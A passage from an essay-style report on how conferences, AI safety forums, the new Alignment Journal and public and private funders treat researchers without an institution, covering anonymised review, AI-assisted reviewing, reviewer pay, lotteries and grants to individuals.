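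This should leave less room for prestige bias, because a reviewer can check evidence but has to guess how much a result will matter. But prestige can bias judgments of evidence too. In the finance experiment by Huber and colleagues, reviewers who saw the little-known author's name also gave lower marks for whether the data supported the conclusions. TMLR also hides authors' names, which gives some protection against this bias.

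TMLR also takes submissions all year, so an author who hears about it late hasn't missed a deadline. But an employer learns less from an acceptance, since a sound paper can still be unimportant. TMLR gives some papers extra distinctions, which help with this but bring back the judgement of importance that it asks reviewers to set aside.

Workshops lower the barrier to entry in a different way, by accepting short or unfinished papers. They are small meetings, usually attached to a big conference. A four-page submission lets someone who has never written a conference paper learn the format and get a few reviews with little work. However, attending costs about as much as attending the main conference, and a workshop paper counts for less on a CV.

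Researchers who write arguments rather than report experiments can now submit to position paper tracks, which ICML opened in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. These tracks matter more now that arXiv requires peer review before it will post a position paper in computer science. Review by a workshop generally doesn't count, so an unknown author who wants to post an argument for a new way of regulating AI on arXiv needs a full conference track or a journal to review it first.

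### Better feedback with AI

An author who works alone may have nobody to read a draft, and AI feedback can partly make up for that. ICML 2026 offered eligible authors AI feedback on one paper each before submission, and the feedback usually arrived within a day, according to a survey of such tools by the Alignment Journal, a new journal founded by safety researchers.

The survey also describes a much larger trial at AAAI-26, a general AI conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received one AI-written review alongside the human ones. Each AI review cost less than a dollar and included no score or recommendation on acceptance. In 5,834 questionnaire responses, people rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine measures, including catching technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or significant, and they tended to pick at small faults.

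Only 13.8% of AAAI's reviewers said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, so it probably changed few decisions. But a list of technical errors is useful to authors whatever the decision, especially to those who would not otherwise get such a list.

In 2025, ICLR ran an AI program on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. It privately showed reviewers which of their comments were vague or already answered in the paper. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. When people compared the two versions without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the reviews became clearer, but clearer reviews aren't necessarily fairer to unknown authors.

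### Names and videos at STOC 2027

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has moved away from anonymity. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions for 2027 are therefore public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

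Putting names on submissions discourages people from sending in work they can't defend, but it also removes any protection anonymity would have given a researcher with no institution and no earlier papers.

The video could make up for some of that. A reviewer who has watched someone explain a proof has more evidence than the text alone, which a model could have written. In the earlier formula for statistical discrimination, the video raises *r*, the reliability of the impression, so the average for the author's group counts for less. But it also reveals the author's accent, age and ease in front of a camera, which can introduce other biases. A recorded talk is also easier to fake than answers to live questions, because someone can read a script that a model wrote.

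Submissions have risen under the new rules. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice the 800 or so of previous editions. Nobody can tell from that total how many there would have been without the rules, or which rule had what effect. Once the decisions are out, anyone could use the list to compare acceptance rates for authors with and without an institution, which would be much harder at a conference that keeps rejected papers secret.

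### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum decide what people see

Forums mostly publish first and filter afterwards. Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and submit a post without a fee, endorser or affiliation. Moderators check what newcomers write. Readers then vote, and votes from users who have received many upvotes count for more. Popular posts stay on the front page, while others soon drop off it.

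This removes the obstacles the engineer would face at arXiv, but voters can see who wrote each post. An author with followers can expect some of them to read it in the first few hours, when votes matter most. A good post by an unknown author can rank low simply because few people opened it.

LessWrong's moderators have also considered tighter limits on newcomers. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a member of the team suggested that users be allowed one comment a day and one post a week by default, and more if readers had upvoted their contributions. The team also considered listing rejected posts publicly, and now does so. Readers can therefore check whether the moderators are rejecting good work, which they can't do with papers that arXiv declines.

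Many of those rejected posts appear to have been written by a language model. The new member who wrote *A letter to the editor* read the moderators' comments to learn what the site didn't allow, and was surprised by how often they gave AI writing as the reason for rejecting a post. An earlier rule, set out in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, let authors put AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, without worrying about its quality.

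The 2026 update, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, is stricter. It requires AI text to go in marked blocks and counts wording borrowed from a model as AI text. The site automatically rejects any post that scores above a certain threshold on its AI detector, whoever wrote it. Previously, it was more lenient with users whom moderators had already approved.

Applying the same threshold to everyone takes away an advantage of being known. It also spares readers from guessing whether a fluent post by a stranger has any thought behind it. But it disadvantages people who have good ideas and write English badly. A researcher at a university can ask a colleague to fix the sentences, and the forum will treat the result as human writing, while someone working alone who asks a model to do the same may have the post rejected. LessWrong could find out how often this happens by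 having people read a sample of the posts its detector rejects.

### The complaint about membership

The Alignment Forum is a smaller, filtered version of LessWrong, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. Only members can post to the forum directly, but they can promote other people's posts and comments to it. The forum's moderators decide whom to invite as members.

In 2021 a PhD student who worked on interpretability complained that outsiders could not tell how the Alignment Forum chose its members. According to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the student applied three times and never got a reply. The student was writing a long review of interpretability research with a co-author who was already a member. About six months after first applying, the student learned through the co-author, who had asked a moderator, that the usual way in was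 to post on LessWrong and wait for the moderators to notice. After the review came out, a moderator declined to promote the student to membership, and it emerged that nobody on the team was responsible for promotions.

A moderator apologised and explained that the application form was really a way to send in information. The team invited people in rounds, and hardly ever chose anyone without a long record of good alignment work. The bar was high because members act as curators. Most people whose posts appear on the Forum are not members, and anyone can comment on the LessWrong version of a post and have a good comment promoted, usually within a day.

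The moderator also defended keeping the Forum selective. Almost every researcher the team asked while setting it up said they would not take part in an open forum, because the quality of open forums is so low. The moderators did not have enough time to run trial memberships.

The student accepted much of this but still called it a "waiting-and-hoping game". Authors could not ask for a post to be promoted or find out why it hadn't been. The student suggested a separate channel on the Forum for newcomers and said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference.

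The moderator gave a good reason for having few members but not for leaving applicants uninformed. The team could have fixed that with one clear paragraph on the form. The Forum also seems to have its own credential in place of academic ones, a reputation on a particular website. More people can earn that reputation, but it takes a long time to build. This student had a university, a research record and a co-author inside the Forum, and lacked only the moderators' trust. An engineer with no degree and two years of respected LessWrong posts might have had a better chance.

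### Is the field too closed, or just fast?

The argument over membership is part of a wider criticism that AI safety is insular, with researchers writing mainly for each other on their own sites. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a progress report on a publication that tries to connect alignment research with academia, lists complaints from both sides. Some academics find alignment research sloppy, and say that it reinvents existing methods and avoids the strongest criticism. Some alignment researchers find academia slow, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers think there is a lot of truth in many of these complaints, though they are often misdirected.

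The main argument for reviewing work on a forum instead of in a journal is speed. In an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Pablo (2022) quotes the founders of the Alignment Forum, who wrote that they might have started a journal twenty years earlier, but that an online forum allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

Forum feedback is certainly faster, since comments can arrive within hours, but "more comprehensive" is harder to defend. The Alignment Journal describes feedback on forums as extremely uneven, and says that experts often don't review work in depth unless it is among the most popular. Its founders have an interest in saying so, but people on LessWrong have noticed the same problem. In the discussion of *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one participant guessed that two experienced researchers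 could write good reviews of alignment posts, but were busy and didn't expect reviewing to achieve much.

So the speed mostly benefits authors people already want to read. A well-known researcher may get ten expert comments by the evening, while the engineer may get none and have no way to tell whether readers found her post wrong, dull or obvious, or never saw it. A journal editor at least has to find someone to read any paper that passes the first check.

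Reviewers who read a paper may still not give useful feedback. In the comments on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, someone with several physics papers recalled that the only helpful thing a reviewer had ever done was point out a typo in an equation. The post had suggested that the Alignment Forum was not especially open to new ideas, but the commenter doubted that a journal would set a lower bar.

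### A trial run at ILIAD

ILIAD is a conference on the theory of AI alignment. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers decided to publish proceedings, partly to find out whether an alignment journal could work. They had worried about getting too few submissions, but they got enough and thought the quality was good.

The reviewing went less well. The organisers had every author review two papers chosen at random, so people often had to judge work outside their expertise. The nine papers in the first issue took more than eight months to appear. This was awkward for a field that had avoided journals because they were slow, and the organisers called it "silly".

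For the second issue, in 2025, the organisers aimed for two months and paid reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. They estimated that an average paper cost about $850, for 2.5 reviews at $300 each and a $100 summary. Reviewers returned their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors' replies, possibly because the payments didn't depend on the later discussion or because the conference deadline had passed.

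Several features of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* suit people without an institution, though the organisers did not design it specifically for them. Authors could submit a manuscript in any format, including one written for the Alignment Forum. With only about 25 submissions, editors planned to give some mentoring as well as a decision, which helps people who don't know how to write a paper. Anyone could submit an unsolicited review and be eligible for payment. The editors asked whether at least a few researchers would find a paper much more useful than what already existed, rather than whether it was new enough to publish.

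Mentoring may be the most valuable of these for a beginner, but it is the hardest to keep up as a venue grows. The organisers expected to separate it from the editors' other work if submissions increased.

### What the Alignment Journal publishes

According to *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026), the journal that grew out of this experience opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. Before that, authors needed an invitation, though they could email the editors to ask for one. Eight senior editors, including academics and researchers at safety non-profits, make the scholarly decisions. Donors fund the journal, and there are no plans to charge authors.

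The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope. It wants work whose significance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a formal framework or a precise conceptual argument. It welcomes experiments if they test a claim of that kind, and it also welcomes negative results. Editors judge whether a paper is correct, whether it deepens understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The last criterion is much stricter than TMLR's.

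The journal's editors reject without review any interpretability paper that reports what someone found in a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would most likely have rejected some of the best-known work by outsiders for this reason, including the original posts on the logit lens and the glitch tokens described earlier. The editors also decline papers that test a model's abilities without advancing theory, and are unlikely for now to review papers on AI governance.

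The engineer's paper may not suit the journal, which welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems but not results about attacks and defences that ignore theory. She would have a better chance if she could prove that every monitor of a certain type must miss some kinds of sabotage. A mathematician working alone on decision theory is a better fit, and has had few other places to send such work.

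### Who can see whom

The Alignment Journal doesn't hide authors from reviewers. Its founders consider it "hopeless" to try, because authors post preprints and language models can guess who wrote a text. Every submission must already be on a recognised preprint server under the authors' names. Reviewers stay anonymous to the authors during review. The journal plans to publish reviewers' names by default if it accepts the paper and keep them secret if it rejects it.

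The evidence on double-blind review suggests that the journal loses something, though perhaps not much, by letting every reviewer know who the authors are. Reviewers clearly favour famous names when they can see them. Blinding would be less effective in alignment theory, a small field in which most reviewers will recognise the leading authors anyway. But calling it "hopeless" is too strong, since only a minority of ICML's reviewers admitted looking up a paper they were reviewing.

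The preprint rule could be a bigger obstacle than the visible names. The accepted servers are arXiv and four others, which specialise in the social sciences, philosophy, psychology and computational complexity. For an experiment on AI agents, arXiv is the obvious choice, so someone who can't find an endorser there may be unable to submit to the journal. The journal's published exception covers types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept, but not people who can't post there. Adding Zenodo to the list would solve this with almost no downside, since the journal's editors check each paper anyway.

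The journal also plans to announce papers publicly once they have passed that first check. If an announced paper is never published, people can infer that the journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it. Any researcher who sees the announcement can volunteer to review the paper, and the editor decides whether to accept the offer. This gives an author who knows nobody a good way to find an interested expert, and perhaps a future collaborator.

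### Paying for a careful review

The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, which they compare with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. In the features and policies that the Alignment Journal proposed before it opened, a reviewer would earn:

- $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
- double that amount if the review is excellent
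- $100 for each week before the four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a summary called a reviewer abstract

Here is how that works out for a 20-page paper:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Basic payment: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Early delivery | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
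| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

One reviewer of each kind would cost $2,100, and a second standard review would bring the total to $2,700, close to the founders' estimate. On a paper of this length, an excellent review earns the same bonus as finishing five weeks early. The deadline is too short for anyone to finish that early, so the payment schedule rewards care more than speed. On a five-page paper, the basic payment is $200, and a reviewer could earn another $200 either by writing an excellent review or by finishing two weeks early.

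Payment is a response to tired, unpaid reviewers who skim a paper and rely on the author's reputation. If paid reviewers read more closely, they should give reputation less weight. That is plausible but untested, and a paid reviewer can still be biased. The founders also worry that editors, who judge which reviews are excellent, might favour reviewers they know. If the payments do harm, the founders plan to change or drop them.

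The scheme may help unaffiliated people more as reviewers than as authors. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, but someone living on savings usually can. Two excellent reviews at $1,500 each would earn $3,000, nearly a tenth of John Wentworth's $35,000 grant, and the reviewer could show employers a published review with their name on it. But the editors choose reviewers for their expertise, so a volunteer with no record still has to convince them that they have it. By the time it opened, the Alignment Journal was advertising paid reviews with a bonus for early ones, but its homepage didn't state the rates.

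### An abstract written by a reviewer

Each accepted paper will appear with a second abstract, in which a reviewer explains what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. Authors don't have to agree with this abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they find it unacceptable.

The second issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* tried this. In his abstract for a paper on decision theory by Abram Demski, Daniel Herrmann warned that the formalism was dense and the theorems relied on strong assumptions. He wrote that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", because the paper's real contribution was to clarify concepts. Reviewers had been asked to describe specific faults and avoid an overall verdict, so that readers could judge for themselves. The organisers had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers, but very few occurred.

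The expert summary would do more than anything else the journal plans to get good but overlooked work read. A researcher who has never heard of the engineer has little reason to spend two hours on her paper, but might spend two minutes on a summary by an expert with no stake in it. If the expert signs the summary, their reputation partly makes up for her lack of one. But the summary helps only after a paper is accepted, so it does nothing for anyone whose paper the editors decline at the start.

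For that first check, the Alignment Journal is developing an AI tool that looks for mistakes an editor can quickly confirm. The check doesn't require the author's identity. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors, who could consider the criticism, fix any real problems and resubmit. Editors will probably also see the results of an AI-text detector, but they would use them only as a reason to look more closely, which is less strict than LessWrong's automatic rejection.

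When the journal opened, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. It had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for them, and two of the papers had no reviewer yet. It plans to publish aggregated data about its decisions, which could include how unaffiliated authors fare, but the samples will be small for years. If 20 of its first 100 submissions came from unaffiliated authors, and it accepted 30% of those and 50% of the rest, the gap could easily be due to chance.

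## What have funders done to reach people without an institution?

Some charities that fund AI safety research pay individuals directly, but many public funders give money only to organisations. Public funders have tried to make review fairer by hiding applicants' names, giving reputation less weight and drawing some winners at random. These reforms mostly help little-known people who already have an institution.

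### Who is allowed to hold the money

The engineer with the paper on monitoring AI agents could not get an ordinary grant from the US National Science Foundation. Under Chapter I of the agency's guide for applicants, unaffiliated individuals can't submit proposals or receive funding directly.

The reason is accounting rather than science. Anyone who receives federal money must be able to follow detailed rules on administration, permitted costs and audits. Universities have offices for this, and the university, rather than the researcher, normally submits the proposal officially. NSF advises people without an institution to join one that can meet the rules. It makes an exception for applicants to its postdoctoral fellowships, but that doesn't help someone without a doctorate.

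Requiring applicants to have an organisation with proper accounts makes public money easier to trace. But the rule excludes people before anyone reads their proposals, so fairer reviewing can't help them.

The engineer could set up her own organisation, since NSF accepts proposals from non-profit research laboratories and sometimes from small companies. She would then have to register it and keep its accounts to federal standards, which is a lot of work for one eight-month project.

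### Borrowing a charity

Fiscal sponsorship is a simpler solution. A registered charity receives the grant on the researcher's behalf, takes a fee, pays the researcher's salary or expenses, and reports to the funder. In the US, the charity must keep legal control of how the researcher spends the money.

Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10%, which would be $1,750 to $3,500 on a grant the size of John Wentworth's $35,000. If that grant had to last eight months, a 10% fee would use up about 24 days of funding. American universities have often added more than 50% to the direct costs of federal grants for overheads, although that also helps to pay for buildings and laboratories.

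Researchers also have to persuade a sponsor to accept them. The sponsor takes on some responsibility for what they do, so it will want to know who they are. A small charity used to private donations may not want to deal with federal rules, so sponsorship is more useful for getting money from foundations than from NSF. The AI Alignment Foundation offers independent researchers both grants and sponsorship, which could save them from finding each separately.

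### Hubble proposals without names

The best-known experiment with anonymous proposals involved applications for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which allocates the time, can accept only about one proposal in five. Berkowitz (2021) reports in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* that from 2001 to 2012, proposals led by men succeeded 23.5% of the time and those led by women 18.6%. STScI tried removing the lead scientist's name from the list of team members, but nothing changed.

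STScI then asked two social scientists to watch a round of review (Strolger and Natarajan 2019, *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*). The social scientists found gender bias in the panel discussions, where people talked a lot about applicants' track records, but not in the grades that reviewers gave on their own.

From 2018, applicants had to write proposals that didn't reveal who they were, for instance by citing their own papers as if someone else had written them. A staff member called a "leveler" sat in on each panel and could stop the discussion if it turned to the applicants. After ranking the proposals, the panel could look at the names to check that each team was able to do the work, though most panels chose not to in the first year.

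First-time winners rose from about 5% of the scientists leading successful Hubble proposals to 30%. Watkins puts the earlier figure at 6% in *HST Cycle 32* (2024), a presentation for STScI. The share was still about 30% in 2025. According to STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025), 151 of 800 proposals were accepted that year, and 41 of the 136 people leading the accepted proposals had never led a Hubble project before.

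The rise from 5% to 30% is in newcomers' share of the winners, as *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (2022) correctly reports. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of a European X-ray telescope, incorrectly describes it as a rise in early-career scientists' *success rate*. Newcomers can increase their share just by submitting more proposals. If they had submitted the same share of proposals as before, their success rate relative to everyone else's would have had to rise about eightfold. That is far more than hiding names achieved at the conferences described earlier, so many more newcomers probably applied. Encouraging them to apply is useful too, but an increase in applications doesn't show that reviewers had been that biased.

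The study of the European telescope found no strong case for anonymous proposals there, because men and women already had similar results. That doesn't show whether newcomers would benefit. At ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, people proposing for the first or second time generally got the worst rankings. ALMA hid proposers' names from reviewers in 2021, but it also began having other applicants review most proposals, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

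NASA now uses anonymous review in most of its research grant programmes. One of its programme managers told Berkowitz that established scientists could previously "get away with things that early-career scientists would not", such as leaving out scientific detail. However, first-time applicants usually have an institution, and Strolger and Natarajan listed institution type among the things STScI had yet to analyse.

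### Hiding names on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ran a more controlled test. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) used 1,200 applications that NIH had already reviewed. Of these, 400 came from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar scores and careers, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. Three new reviewers read each original application, and three others read a version without names and institutions. NIH scores applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

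| Lead scientist | Average score with names | Average score without names |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Removing the names roughly halved the gap, but only because white scientists' scores got worse. In the comparison that Nakamura and colleagues had planned in advance, a narrowing this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, but the comparison with the random group was statistically significant. When ICLR hid names, famous authors' scores also fell, and nobody else's clearly rose.

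Reviewers may have been giving well-known scientists extra credit. Or the redacted applications may have made less sense, because the applicants had expected reviewers to know who they were. For example, someone famous for a technique might not have explained it in full. If the second explanation is right, the effect would fade as people learned to write anonymous applications.

In the same study, applications from the fifth of institutions with the least NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse, after adjusting for factors such as career stage. The difference is averaged over both versions of the applications, so it doesn't show whether hiding names helped those institutions.

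Removing and checking the identifying details took 4 to 12 hours per application, and reviewers could still name the scientist or research group 22% of the time. It takes less work to have applicants leave the details out themselves, as the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation has done for its young investigator awards. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, 2024) compared the results before and after the foundation made this change. Applicants from the top ten institutions had been 1.6 times as likely as the average applicant to reach the second stage, and this fell to 1.2 times. For applicants from institutions outside the main rankings, the figure rose from 0.70 to 0.88.

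Part of that improvement was automatic. The foundation received fewer applications after the change and invited 43% of applicants to the second stage instead of 30%. The ratio between two groups' success rates moves towards 1 as a funder accepts more people. Comparing odds largely avoids this problem. By my calculation from the published figures, the odds for a top-ten applicant were about 3.5 times those for an applicant from outside the rankings before the change, and about 1.8 times afterwards. The advantage still fell by about half, though different people applied in different years, and all of them were junior faculty.

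### NIH stops scoring reputation

NIH has tried to reduce the influence of reputation without hiding names. Under rules that NIH (2023) announced for applications due from 25 January 2025, reviewers score a project on its importance and on its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the scientists or their institution, but mark the expertise and resources as "appropriate" or describe what is missing.

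This should make it harder for a vague project to get a high mark just because it comes from Harvard. But reviewers still know who applied, and still consider expertise and resources when they set the overall score. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) reports interviews with panel chairs, which can show what reviewers think of the new system but not whether different people now get funded.

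Another change could work against this one. Since November 2025, NIH has told its institutes not to rely on score cut-offs, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*. In August 2026, it proposed hiding overall scores from staff and applicants. They would see only whether an application was in the top 25%, in the next 25%, or too weak to discuss, according to NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026).

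Staff would then have more freedom to choose between applications in the same group. They could use that freedom to support an unknown laboratory or to pick names they recognise. Outsiders could also find it harder to check for bias, because an outcome test needs to compare applications with the same score. But NIH's research grants go to institutions and small businesses, so none of this helps the engineer unless she joins or starts one.

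### Drawing winners at random

A partial lottery limits how much reviewers' preferences matter once a proposal is good enough. Three European funders have tried it in different ways.

From 2017 to 2020, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used a lottery to award some of the grants in a programme for risky ideas. The grants were worth up to €120,000. A jury read short, anonymous proposals and chose its favourites. The foundation then drew more winners from the other proposals that the jury considered good enough, which gave unusual ideas a second chance.

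The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Assessors decide only whether each proposal is good enough, and the academy draws the winners from those that are. It has reported receiving more applications and making awards to a wider range of institutions. Independent scholars can also apply, so someone without an employer could use a grant to study the ethics or politics of AI, though the academy expects a doctorate or equivalent experience.

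Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots among proposals, but only when they are close to the cut-off and a panel can't separate them. This affects few applicants, and most of them would have had a fair chance anyway.

How much a lottery helps an outsider depends on the score the funder requires for entry. In the earlier example, reviewers who guessed from reputation rated the engineer's work 5.5 when the bar was 5.8, so she had no chance. If every proposal rated 5 or more entered a draw and half of them won, she would have a 50% chance. If entry required a 5.6, the same half-point deduction would still keep her out.

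The drawback of a lottery is that it doesn't use whatever reviewers know about which eligible proposals are best. Near the cut-off, reviewers probably don't know much about this, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed.

### Safety funders that pay individuals

Private funders don't have to follow federal grant rules. For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious one for an unaffiliated safety researcher to apply to. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to, says the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average.

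Funding decisions on independent research were often close. *The grant decision boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund's list of lightly fictionalised applications that it narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend for independent work on detecting deception. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one fund manager wrote that rough estimates of the value of whole classes of grants, including grants to independent researchers, had shaped their thinking. Those estimates are the "group average" in the formula for statistical discrimination, so an applicant's chances depended partly on how other independent researchers had done.

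Few people have followed up on what grantees achieved. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher himself, reviewed 23 of the fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse, and he couldn't find enough information about the other six. Because the review covers so few grants and relies on one person's judgment, it shows only that a fair number of them went well.

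The fund closed in 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, explains that the managers wanted to do other work and that some of the grants he liked best were legally awkward. Grants to individuals, for example, could take a disproportionate amount of time and create risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. He found himself choosing grants with the charity's limits in mind. Organisations were therefore easier to fund than individuals, even for a private fund set up to support unusual projects.

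Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also accepts applications from individuals at any time. Grants will typically be below $150,000. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for only 23 grants of the old fund's average size, and is trying to raise more. Its founders think the field mainly lacks new organisations, so they may favour someone who wants to start one over someone who wants to work alone for a year. They promise quarterly reports on what they fund and why. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says it can't rely on its assessment of the old fund to judge the new one.

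About three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money, some $2.8 million, is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, started it. The platform expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold another about every three months. Individuals can apply, as can companies and groups outside the US.

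Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, in which evaluators rank the projects they would fund and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $40,000 project, a donor giving $9 million would pay $36,000 and one giving $1 million would pay $4,000. The platform normally takes 3% for itself and 2% for the evaluators.

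The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, has used the S-Process for longer. It has generally required applicants to have an organisation or a charity willing to receive the money, so an individual would need a fiscal sponsor. The fund regularly changes its assessors, according to its own description, which the grants directory Granted AI reproduces. It also has a small committee that makes grants without taking applications, but these can't reach people the committee doesn't know about.

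The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on advanced AI, according to Transformer. In 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research and let independent researchers apply. Applicants first sent a short summary, so people the funder didn't know could find out whether it was interested before spending weeks on a full proposal.

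Manifund gives experienced people in the field their own budgets, often of $50,000 or more, to spend on projects that anyone can list on its website. An applicant has to convince only one of these people. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers larger grants, from £50,000 to £1 million per project, which suit a team better than a person working alone. It chose 60 projects in its first round.

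None of these funders appears to publish separate acceptance rates for people without an institution.

### Computing power and access to models

Some researchers need access to models more than a salary. The engineer's experiment involves running AI agents many times, and AI companies charge for each run. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its models, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. If one run costs $2, $1,000 pays for 500 runs, which may be enough to test one monitoring system but not to compare ten.

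Public computing programmes can offer much more, but like public grants, they often require applicants to belong to an institution. The US government's pilot of a national AI research resource, for example, was designed for researchers at American universities, non-profits and similar organisations.

Credits also don't help with research that requires looking inside a model, because companies keep the workings of their best models private. An outsider needs an open model for that research, and can rent a suitable processor for a few dollars an hour.

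A company may also suspend the account of someone who tests its model for dangerous behaviour. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety research, and warned that companies might favour certain researchers when granting access. Someone at a well-known university can ask colleagues to contact the company, while the engineer might have only a customer service form.

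### Have personal networks replaced credentials?

Critics say safety funders care less about degrees only because they rely on personal connections. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that the field's close social ties extend to its funders. Lightcone waived its fees on the old fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka had managed that fund too. A commenter on the announcement replied that fees were the smaller problem. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

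Safety funders have tried to stay open to people they don't know. Parikh wanted to preserve a place where people could apply "without needing an introduction", and the new fund's founders expect many of their best grants to go to projects they wouldn't have thought to look for. But an open application form doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will spend as long on a stranger's application as on a friend's.

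The main defence of relying on personal knowledge of applicants is that it gives funders, like employers, evidence about the work. Parikh also argues that people who do safety work are often better judges than full-time grantmakers, who rarely understand any one area deeply and so find it hard to back an overlooked idea. But these practitioners are the people most likely to know the applicants.

The formula for statistical discrimination shows how far this defence goes. Suppose that applicants average 4 out of 10, that the bar is 6, and that two people both make an impression of 7. If *r* is 0.5 for the stranger and 0.9 for a former colleague, the funder's estimates are:

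- 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 for the stranger, who gets nothing
- 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7 for the former colleague, who gets the grant

The funder has treated the stranger fairly here but has learned less about them. Knowing applicants should also make a funder more sceptical of the weak ones. If both applicants made an impression of 3, the estimate would be 3.5 for the stranger and 3.1 for the former colleague. A funder that goes easier on weak applicants it knows than on equally weak strangers is showing favouritism.

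Letting evaluators decide separately can help outsiders. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 20% chance of appealing to each of five evaluators, independently. The chance that at least three like it is 6%, but the chance that at least one does is 67%. The proposal is therefore much more likely to be funded on a platform like Manifund, where one supporter is enough, than by a committee that decides by majority vote. Weak proposals also get through more easily this way, and the advantage shrinks if the evaluators have similar tastes, as five people who share an office may.

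Funders could also use small trial grants to learn more about applicants they don't know. If Lightcone Commons spent 1% of a $15 million round on grants of $5,000, it could give 30 unknown applicants about a month to produce something. Evaluators would then have some work to judge when those people applied for more.
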